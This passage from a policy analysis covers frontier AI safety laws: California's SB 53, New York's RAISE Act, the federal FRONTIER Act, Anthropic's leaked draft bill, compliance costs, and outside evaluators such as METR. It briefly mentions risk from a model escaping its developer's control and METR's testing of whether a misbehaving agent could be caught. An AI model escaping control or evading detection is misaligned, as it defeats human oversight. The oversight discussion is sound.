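After the veto, Newsom convened a panel of experts, and Wiener used its work to write a milder bill, SB 53. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "measure of legislative restraint", according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. SB 53 created no new liability for catastrophes, but it required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

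Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, in September 2025, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* noted. Anthropic pointed out in its endorsement that other leading developers had already adopted similar approaches, but argued that without a law, competition would increasingly tempt them to cut back on safety and disclosure.

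That argument fits both explanations of why companies seek rules. The law put very little burden on the leading companies, but it also stopped them from dropping their practices when a competitor did. SB 53 is not evidence for one motive over the other, because it exempted smaller companies and so bound hardly anyone except the leaders.

Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill days before Anthropic endorsed it. Technology companies had opposed such audits before, but the public record does not show whose objection led to the removal, or that Anthropic asked for it.

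By contrast, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The signed law did not go that far, though it does let the state accept an equivalent federal reporting regime in place of its own incident reports. OpenAI welcomed this as a step towards harmonisation. A year later Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, which overstates its support, since it had asked for a way around most of the law. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen a state law that it once fought, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026).

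New York's RAISE Act changed more than SB 53 did. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December, after technology companies lobbied her, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators brought it closer to California's law. They dropped the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

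Companies did not initiate either law, but Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that both passed after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists. Hochul's changes clearly loosened the RAISE Act as the industry wanted, but she also had her own reason to copy California, since a single standard across two large states is easier to defend against federal attack.

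The companies then split over audits, a requirement California had dropped. Illinois passed a law in 2026, SB 315, that requires them, and OpenAI endorsed it. Politico reported that the endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had often clashed with the company. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported the Senate's frontier safety bill, while OpenAI wrote to legislators objecting to its wording and suggesting something closer to the Illinois law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Lehane has described OpenAI's position there as support for independent audits. These accounts can both be true, because OpenAI was willing to accept what Illinois had already enacted but resisted going further.

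### The push for pre-emption

While states were passing AI laws, much of the industry wanted Congress to stop them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare AI companies from burdensome state laws. The companies would have accepted very little regulation in return. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

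Anthropic broke with the others. Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* on 5 June that Congress should write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for a decade, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The Senate removed the moratorium almost unanimously, and a second attempt later that year also failed. TechCentral.ie described pre-emption as the industry's top legislative priority and said OpenAI was still pushing for it.

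Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 as a substitute for the law that Congress would not pass. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked for a draft federal statute. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the states kept enforcing theirs. In April 2026 Axios called knocking them down "a distant goal". The order was the administration's idea, and Sacks was its main advocate, but it pursued what OpenAI, other large companies and their investors had requested.

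OpenAI's next plan was to work through the states. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", and Politico presented it as the backup strategy for a failing federal campaign. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026) describes states aligning on common safeguards while Washington builds towards a national standard. If the states all passed the same law, the company would no longer need Congress to override 50 different ones. Rockefeller's second choice had been much the same when he could not get federal incorporation.

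Meanwhile OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which backs some candidates who favour the older plan of blocking state AI laws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI replied that the donation was personal. Stan argues that the positions are consistent because in each case the company is trying to decide who writes the rules. A less sinister explanation is that OpenAI wants one set of moderate rules and does not much mind which government provides it. It would be hard for an outsider to tell which explanation is right.

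### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal safety bill also began with a wish to override the states. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a pre-emption bill. LawAI, a research institute, recounts that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. They agreed on federal safety duties in exchange for pre-emption. They published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and introduced its section on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarked that the seven weeks between the two was fast for Congress.

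The July bill sets cumulative duties by size of developer, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lays out.

| Developer | Duties in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
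| Very large | Also retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

An auditor checks whether the developer did what its own framework promised, while a verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough and may inspect unredacted records at any time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) considers them good enough if they reduce risk to the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that believes its model will cure diseases could argue that almost any risk passes this test, so the verifiers' independence matters a great deal. The Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or approved models that turned out not to be safe enough.

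A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could then order the developer to stop developing, releasing or using the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Once the order was in effect, the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify it, and could then go to court. The penalty for ignoring an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, against up to $1 million for breaking the bill's other main duties. State frontier laws cap their penalties at between $1 million and $3 million in total, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted when the June draft proposed the same $10 million daily figure.

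In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" leaves some doubt about whether duties already in force would survive. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules on how people use AI. Public Citizen had called the broader June draft a "disastrous proposal" that Big Tech was celebrating, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Not all of the industry welcomed the draft, however. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described pushback against its audits and data-sharing rules. The draft also protected whistleblowers, but the official summary of the July bill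 lists no such protection.

OpenAI had published its own blueprint in June. Its main proposal was a mandatory test by CAISI before each release, which July's FRONTIER Act does not require. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would often miss it. OpenAI's plan was stricter than the act on when the government must examine a model, but much weaker on what the government could do afterwards. The institute also questioned OpenAI's choice of private assessors, since there were only about five frontier laboratories and a government team might examine them faster and more independently.

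In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's essay on pacing, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessment, cybersecurity protection, incident reports and shared measures of how far AI was speeding up its own development. He wrote that the rules should cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and should not become a way of restricting open models. He also endorsed four California bills then on Newsom's desk, two of them on the qualifications and independence of AI assessors. He admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of the four, and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed the company's mind.

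OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's audits but did not endorse the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). It cannot have started the audit requirement, which was already in the June draft, and no published amendment shows it tightening or loosening the text. Its support may still affect which version wins. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs the House's work on the subject, wanted the government itself to review the most advanced models and said private audits were not enough (amuseonx newsletter, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*). By lobbying for private audits, OpenAI was backing the gentler of the two designs. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating another bill. Sources told Gold (2026) that it was the only one with a chance of passing before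 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

Lehane's deadline has two possible explanations. If the danger is months away, even an imperfect law is better than waiting. But a company that expected the next Congress to be stricter would also want a law before January.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic came under the same suspicion in October. On the 16th, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to a few congressional offices. This is the closest any AI company has come to Kolko's picture of business writing its own regulation. But the FRONTIER Act had already been before Congress for almost three months, so Anthropic was trying to shape federal legislation that others had started.

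CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describe how it would work:

1. Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each laboratory and its frontier models. The laboratory may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
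2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. The department may then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. It cannot suspend the model itself, and no other federal agency may do so either.

The bill defines an imminent risk as a foreseeable and immediate danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also require safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

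The court order is a safeguard against the government. Anthropic's June policy paper (Anthropic, 2026) had listed it as one way to prevent "overbroad discretion". The company had reason to worry, because the Pentagon had banned it in February and in June the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who thought the draft "pretty reasonable", accepted that even someone who took safety seriously might weaken the emergency power if they expected a president to abuse it.

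Bullock still judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and others were harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The main differences are these.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce Department licenses them | They only register |
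| Stopping a model | Secretary orders it; courts review afterwards | A judge must order it |
| Power to write detailed rules | Minimum standards for frameworks and verifiers | Almost none |
| State powers to suspend a model | General laws survive | Apparently overridden |

Bullock argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer laboratories the least bothersome inspection at the lowest price. But he credited the draft with giving evaluators better access to information and having them employed on a continuing basis.

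Calvin concluded that passing the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. The department would have to explain in detail why nothing short of suspension could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to that explanation. The draft would also require the judge to weigh the harm to the developer, but not the harm of letting the model run. Calvin read another clause as stopping states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model.

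These conditions matter more than the court. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, a delay that might be tolerable in an emergency. But if the government has to prove that a catastrophe is imminent and that no alternative would work, it may lose even before a quick and sympathetic judge. Most of its evidence would come from an evaluator the laboratory had chosen and paid.

Some complaints about the draft apply equally to the rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones objected that the government could not act against a model that might kill only a few people, and that the draft concentrated power in one agency. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds and allows federal bodies to restrict a model on these grounds only through an order from the commerce secretary. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no AI incident disclosed so far has come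 near $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still have applied, because the test is the risk of such harm and not the harm itself, but proving that risk from a small incident would be hard.

The draft also looks weak beside Anthropic's own June paper, which said Congress should not pre-empt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, argued that the draft fails this test and in places falls below existing state law, for example on reporting deadlines. He is largely right about the framework, although it listed enforcement powers as options and did not commit Anthropic to all of them. One option would let an agency restrict a model immediately, with the order lapsing if a court did not uphold it. Another would let it act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe, which is easier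 to show than an imminent one. The draft adopted the court requirement and the narrower trigger, but kept the pre-emption that Anthropic had made conditional on stronger federal rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied for the company in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced and answered point by point. Cimino said the company would rewrite the pre-emption wording to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut a model down. He said the existing language already preserved states' liability, child protection and whistleblower laws, and resolved ambiguities in the states' favour. He said the danger thresholds came from California law but agreed it was probably time to reconsider them. He defended requiring a court order to block a model, but conceded that the bar must not be so high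 that the government never uses the power. He expected the company to propose requirements for independent evaluators soon, and said it was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which laboratories pick the most lenient inspector.

He also said the draft contained pre-emption because some members of Congress will not vote for AI legislation unless it restrains regulation somewhere, so a bill without pre-emption might not pass. Obernolte's long search for a Democratic partner makes this believable. The argument is weaker as a defence of the terms Anthropic offered, since Obernolte and Trahan had already agreed on pre-emption in exchange for licensed verifiers and an emergency power that did not need a judge. Mowshowitz added that Anthropic was bargaining with a Congress whose Republican majority was likely to shrink or disappear within weeks.

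The draft would tighten regulation considerably, since current federal law has no binding safety duties for frontier models. It would let a court halt a laboratory's internal use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz, who otherwise criticized the draft harshly, called a big improvement on earlier rules. But the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act where the government could act against Anthropic without its consent. Cimino said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to turn into legislative language. So in September Anthropic asked the public to support a slowdown while the draft it was showing legislators had no way to impose one.

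## Who bears the cost of AI rules

In October, Anthropic's critics complained that its draft bill was too weak to restrain the company. The older charge is that safety rules protect the leading companies from competition, which can be true only if the rules hurt newcomers more than the leaders. In the earlier example of two firms, a $20 million rule closed the smaller firm and took a tenth of the larger one's profit. Whether the AI laws could do the same depends on whom they cover and how much compliance costs.

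### Who is covered

Coverage under every frontier AI law depends first on how much computing was used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. Under the American laws, it also depends on the developer's size.

| Law | Covered at all | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
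| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act | Trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²³ operations | Model took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Audit: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. Licensed verifier: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion over the same period |

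SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires little of a developer that passes the computing test but earns less than $500 million. Such a developer must publish a short report on each new model, with details such as the release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Only companies above that revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and their assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* puts the number of companies the law covers at five to eight.

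New York and California both changed which developers their laws would cover late in the process. New York's bill had covered developers that spent $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators then replaced this test with California's revenue test, which exempts a well-funded laboratory with few customers. California's revenue threshold was $100 million until legislators raised it to $500 million, one of several changes that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says they made "to address opposition concerns". These changes exempted mid-sized developers but not the leading ones. A company that wanted the law to burden its rivals would have preferred the earlier versions.

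*Congress moves at tech pace* counts roughly five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, presumably Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* also counts France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek among frontier developers, but their tier would depend on their revenue and spending, not on how good their models are. The bill adds in the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory that a large company controls counts as large.

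The middle tier's $50 million threshold is a three-year total, or less than $17 million a year, so laboratories can fall into the tier more easily than the figure suggests. The sponsors chose a three-year total to cover laboratories with a lot of capital and hardly any sales. An earlier draft tested only revenue and would have let such laboratories train frontier models with no obligations. The new version mostly closes that gap, but a laboratory must meet both the revenue and spending conditions, so one with no sales would still avoid the audit however much it spent.

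The European rules have no revenue test. Any developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American threshold, must document the model and adopt a copyright policy, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer that expects to pass 10²⁵ may have to tell the European Commission before it finishes training, though it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk (Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*). If any of these laws burdens small developers directly, it is the EU's. The leading AI companies did not start that law and partly opposed it.

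### What compliance costs

The Future Society, a non-profit, made the most detailed estimate in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It priced the strictest version of the EU rules for general-purpose models then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need an outside evaluation, new paperwork, and five extra staff for at least three months to test each model.

| Cost per model | Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations |
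|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.8 million | about €1.4 million |
| Share of total investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The larger model needs about 33 times as much investment as the smaller one, but compliance costs only 1.7 times as much. The smaller developer therefore spends a share of its investment on compliance that is 19 times as large, which is the pattern critics predict. Both shares are tiny, though, and The Future Society used them to argue for stricter rules.

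Its method makes the shares look smaller than they otherwise might. It counted only work beyond the safety testing that developers already did, and it divided the cost of that work by everything a developer invests, including chip purchases. The training run alone costs much less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, on 2024 figures, and €1.4 million is about 1.5 per cent of that.

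Rinehart (2025), an opponent of regulation, reached a similar sum in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* by asking several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with an early version of the RAISE Act, which still required outside audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $300 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $840,000. Asking chatbots to guess is a weak method, and Rinehart took the spread of answers as a sign that nobody can predict the cost.

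*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that compliance with the EU AI Act could reach 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system. The estimate concerns systems in high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It cannot apply to frontier models, because the 2021 proposal for the Act contained no rules for them.

The 2023 estimates may be far too low for thorough outside evaluation. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture costs $200 million a year, several hundred times The Future Society's figure for an outside evaluation of the largest model. No law requires a contract of that size, and it presumably covers much more than one evaluation, but it suggests what evaluators could charge if it became standard for them to keep permanent staff inside the company.

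The next table compares three possible yearly costs with revenue. The first cost is roughly The Future Society's estimate for one large model a year, the second comes from the two-firm example, and the third is the Accenture contract. The leader's revenue is a round, illustrative figure, and the other revenues are the lowest the thresholds allow.

| Developer | Revenue a year | $1.5 million cost | $20 million cost | $200 million cost |
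|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside the FRONTIER Act's audit tier | $17 million | 9% | 120% | 1,200% |
| Just above California's revenue line | $500 million | 0.3% | 4% | 40% |
| Just inside the FRONTIER Act's verifier tier | $1.7 billion | 0.09% | 1.2% | 12% |
| A leader | $50 billion | 0.003% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The first row exaggerates the burden. A company in the audit tier has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or $333 million a year. A $20 million cost would be 6 per cent of that spending. Investors would pay it, since the company earns little from customers, and a laboratory that can raise $1 billion can probably raise the extra money.

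The size of the cost therefore matters more than the exact threshold. A cost of $1.5 million a year would barely affect any company above California's threshold. At $20 million, a company near the threshold would give up 4 per cent of its revenue and the leader 0.04 per cent, which is unfair but would seldom put the smaller company out of business. Somewhere between $20 million and $200 million, the rules would become a serious barrier. Illinois now requires audits, so its law may produce the first real prices for them.

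CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. These laws therefore add almost nothing to the leaders' costs. A newcomer that has never written a safety framework would have to pay for one, so the gap between them could be wider than the table shows, though the leaders paid for theirs earlier.

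### What happened after other rules

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, a 2026 International Monetary Fund paper, is the only direct test of how investors judged the EU AI Act. It is an event study of the Commission's April 2021 proposal that compares companies by how much of their business was in the EU and how fast they were hiring people with AI skills. Companies that scored high on both earned higher returns around the announcement than other companies.

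The paper attributes the effect to experience with European regulation, an asset it calls "jurisdictional capital". A company that already knows the regulators can adapt to a new law more cheaply. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with earlier compliance experience. In later years, AI-hiring companies with deep roots in the EU earned a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors had shallower roots.

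This gives some support to the protection charge, since a costly law helped the companies best prepared for it. However, the paper found that the gains went to experienced companies and that neither size nor lobbying explained them. The gains are also relative, so experienced companies could do better than others even if the law lowered the value of both.

These findings apply less to frontier AI than the paper's subject suggests. Event studies need share prices, so they leave out start-ups, and this one left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private in 2021. The proposal investors were reacting to included no duties for general-purpose models. A draft had also leaked the week before, so Binder's warning that investors usually see a rule coming applies here too.

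Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has a longer record. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 leading websites were using when enforcement began in May 2018. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these vendors by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the vendor market became 17 per cent more concentrated by the study's measure, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

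Those overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, which critics of regulation tend to leave out. They lasted only among advertising vendors, whom regulators were watching most closely. Later research found a more lasting loss among apps. In 2022 Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors reported that the law had driven about a third of the apps out of Google's app store, and that the entry of new apps had fallen by half.

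Small developers could lose business even under AI rules that exempt them. Unlike such rules, the GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, but the small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, not because they could not afford to comply. The customers apparently felt safer with familiar names because a website could get into trouble for its vendors' conduct. Similarly, a bank choosing a model may prefer one from a developer that has passed an outside audit, and an exempt developer has no audit to show. It could volunteer for one, but then it would pay the cost that the exemption was meant to spare it.

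Evidence from American AI laws is thinner. Gies College of Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025) describes two studies by accounting researchers William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, who found that state and local AI mandates made investors see companies as less risky but reduced innovation. They blamed much of the loss on inconsistent and uncertain rules. This gives some support to the companies' case for a single national law, though the mandates mostly governed how businesses use AI rather than how developers train it.

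### Open models and firms that build on them

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not rule out open models, because their cybersecurity duties cover only weights the developer has not released.

The FRONTIER Act could still discourage open release by the largest developers. The U.S. House text lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to publish a new report. In the top tier, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the model's benefits outweighed its risks. Because a release of weights cannot be undone, a careful verifier might well refuse to approve it. Meta is the company most exposed to this. Smaller American developers of open models would face no verifier.

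Developers of open models in Europe are less secure, because their exemption from the EU's documentation duties ends at 10²⁵ training operations, a threshold that has not changed as training runs have grown. The Future Society counted two models above it in late 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Epoch AI's count of 30 by early 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. An open developer that wants to keep up with the leaders will probably have to exceed the threshold and take on the duties for systemic risk. Many such developers give their models away, so they have less revenue to cover the cost.

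Companies that build on someone else's model also need to know whether adapting it makes them frontier developers. Both California's SB 53 and the House bill count fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53's definition of a developer refers to the computing that the person has used, so a start-up that lightly adapts a large open model should fall outside it. The House bill's definition is looser, and a start-up might want it clarified. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests a clearer rule, under which fine-tuning would matter only if it used more than 15 per cent of the computing used to train the original model. For a 10²⁶ model, that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, which few small companies would spend.

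An emergency order under the House bill could also affect start-ups that build on open models. Unless the order said otherwise, it would apply to any model made by modifying the weights of the suspended one. It would bind the original developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. A start-up whose product ran on a modified version of a suspended open model might not know whether the order bound it until a court decided.

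Builders already face larger costs from rules on particular uses of AI. In 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that complying with the EU's rules for one high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The initial cost would be 12 per cent of annual revenue for a start-up with $5 million of revenue, a far larger share than any frontier law would cost a company just above California's threshold.

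In 2022, OpenAI lobbied for the principle that risk lies in how a model is used, not in the model itself, which leaves the costs of the high-risk rules with its customers. The final Act softened this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). OpenAI may simply have wanted to avoid the cost itself, but the effect was to leave it with smaller firms, which counting the companies above each threshold would not show.

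Small American companies complained loudest about the same kind of rule. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that dozens of small businesses and start-ups in Colorado objected to a 2024 state law requiring those who develop or use certain AI systems to guard against harm in advance. Cato argues that the main loss from such laws is invisible because it is the products that nobody builds. This is true of any regulation, and it makes the size of the loss hard to check. Colorado's law has no bearing on whether rules for frontier AI protect Anthropic.

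### Scarce assessors and slow reviews

A rule can also exclude newcomers if they cannot find anyone to certify them. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, accepts that the FRONTIER Act would not send "a garage lab" to a licensing board, but sees the danger in the market for assessors. If only a few organisations can do the work and each takes months to schedule, a company with billions in revenue can keep one on retainer while a smaller company waits.

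The bill's timetable makes this worse for latecomers. Companies already in the audit tier when the bill became law would have a year to hire an auditor, while those that entered later would have 90 days. The verifier requirement would begin a year after the Commerce Department first licensed a verifier with room for a client, so one verifier with room for one client would start that year for all five companies. After that, a company that grew into the top tier would again have 90 days. It would know in advance that it was nearing the threshold, because its spending accumulates over three years, but it would be looking for a verifier after the leaders had chosen theirs. The leaders are also hiring auditors now, since the White House has given them until 31 December to do so.

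Legislators know about the shortage. An early version of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give what the California Assembly committee called a "nascent industry" time to grow, and a later version dropped the audits. The House bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are and what keeps others out of the market. Amuse on X replies that a report on a concentrated market comes too late. It proposes that assessors publish their waiting times and that developers keep a valid assessment when they change assessors. Both proposals would help entrants without reducing safety much.

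The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that favours the bill, expects it to attract new assessors, including former engineers from the AI companies and people from insurance. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Such a market may develop, but with only about five buyers in the top tier it will be small, and a verifier that loses one client could lose a fifth of its possible business.

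Delays also favour large companies, because they can survive them. A provisional emergency order followed by a final one could stop a model for 135 days. A company with several models could sell the others in the meantime, but a start-up with one model would have no others to sell. Amuse on X points out that investors and engineers would leave before the case ended. But these orders require an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would let the commerce secretary restrict only certain uses or customers. Outside such emergencies, the FRONTIER Act does not require developers to wait for approval before releasing a model. The mandatory government review that Josh Gottheimer wants could cause delays, though these would mostly affect the leading developers if the review covered only the most advanced models.

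### Thresholds that drift

California's $500 million threshold is not tied to inflation, so with inflation at 3 per cent a year it would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can make them. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation.

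Cheaper computing has a similar effect on the 10²⁶ threshold. If computing became 30 per cent cheaper every year (an invented rate), a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $24 million in 2028, and many more start-ups could afford one. Under SB 53 they would owe only the short report and the incident reports until their revenue passed $500 million, so the change should do them little harm. The EU's rules depend on computing alone, so there they would take on the full duties for systemic risk.

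The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting a new under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds after weighing inflation, training costs and efficiency gains, and it requires a review at least every two years. This protects growing companies better than California's law does, but it leaves a gap in safety because the under secretary could never lower a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom convened after his veto, warned that training compute is a poor proxy for risk when used alone, and that better algorithms could make any compute threshold out of date very quickly. If a company learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it would have no obligations under the bill until Congress changed the law.

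## How AI oversight can be protected from capture

A well-chosen threshold achieves little if the people who enforce the rule depend on the companies it covers. Anyone who checks a frontier model needs expertise that is rare outside the laboratories and access that only the laboratories can give. Someone also has to pay for the work, and the laboratories have the most money. Outside evaluators, who test models or audit a developer's safety practices, have so far had to negotiate access and funding with the companies they judge.

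### Access on the developer's terms

The non-profit METR has negotiated the most access. It measures what AI agents can do and whether developers could detect and stop one that misbehaved. Its early work depended on developers' goodwill. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it described its tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots and said no formal arrangements committed companies to give it access.

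In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessors have. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

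Anthropic and OpenAI had first asked for much more control over what evaluators published. In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised something similar. Yet both companies were privately seeking strict control as late as 5 October, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the company. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The agreements it signed in November with METR and three other organisations also let it ask for publication to be delayed, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

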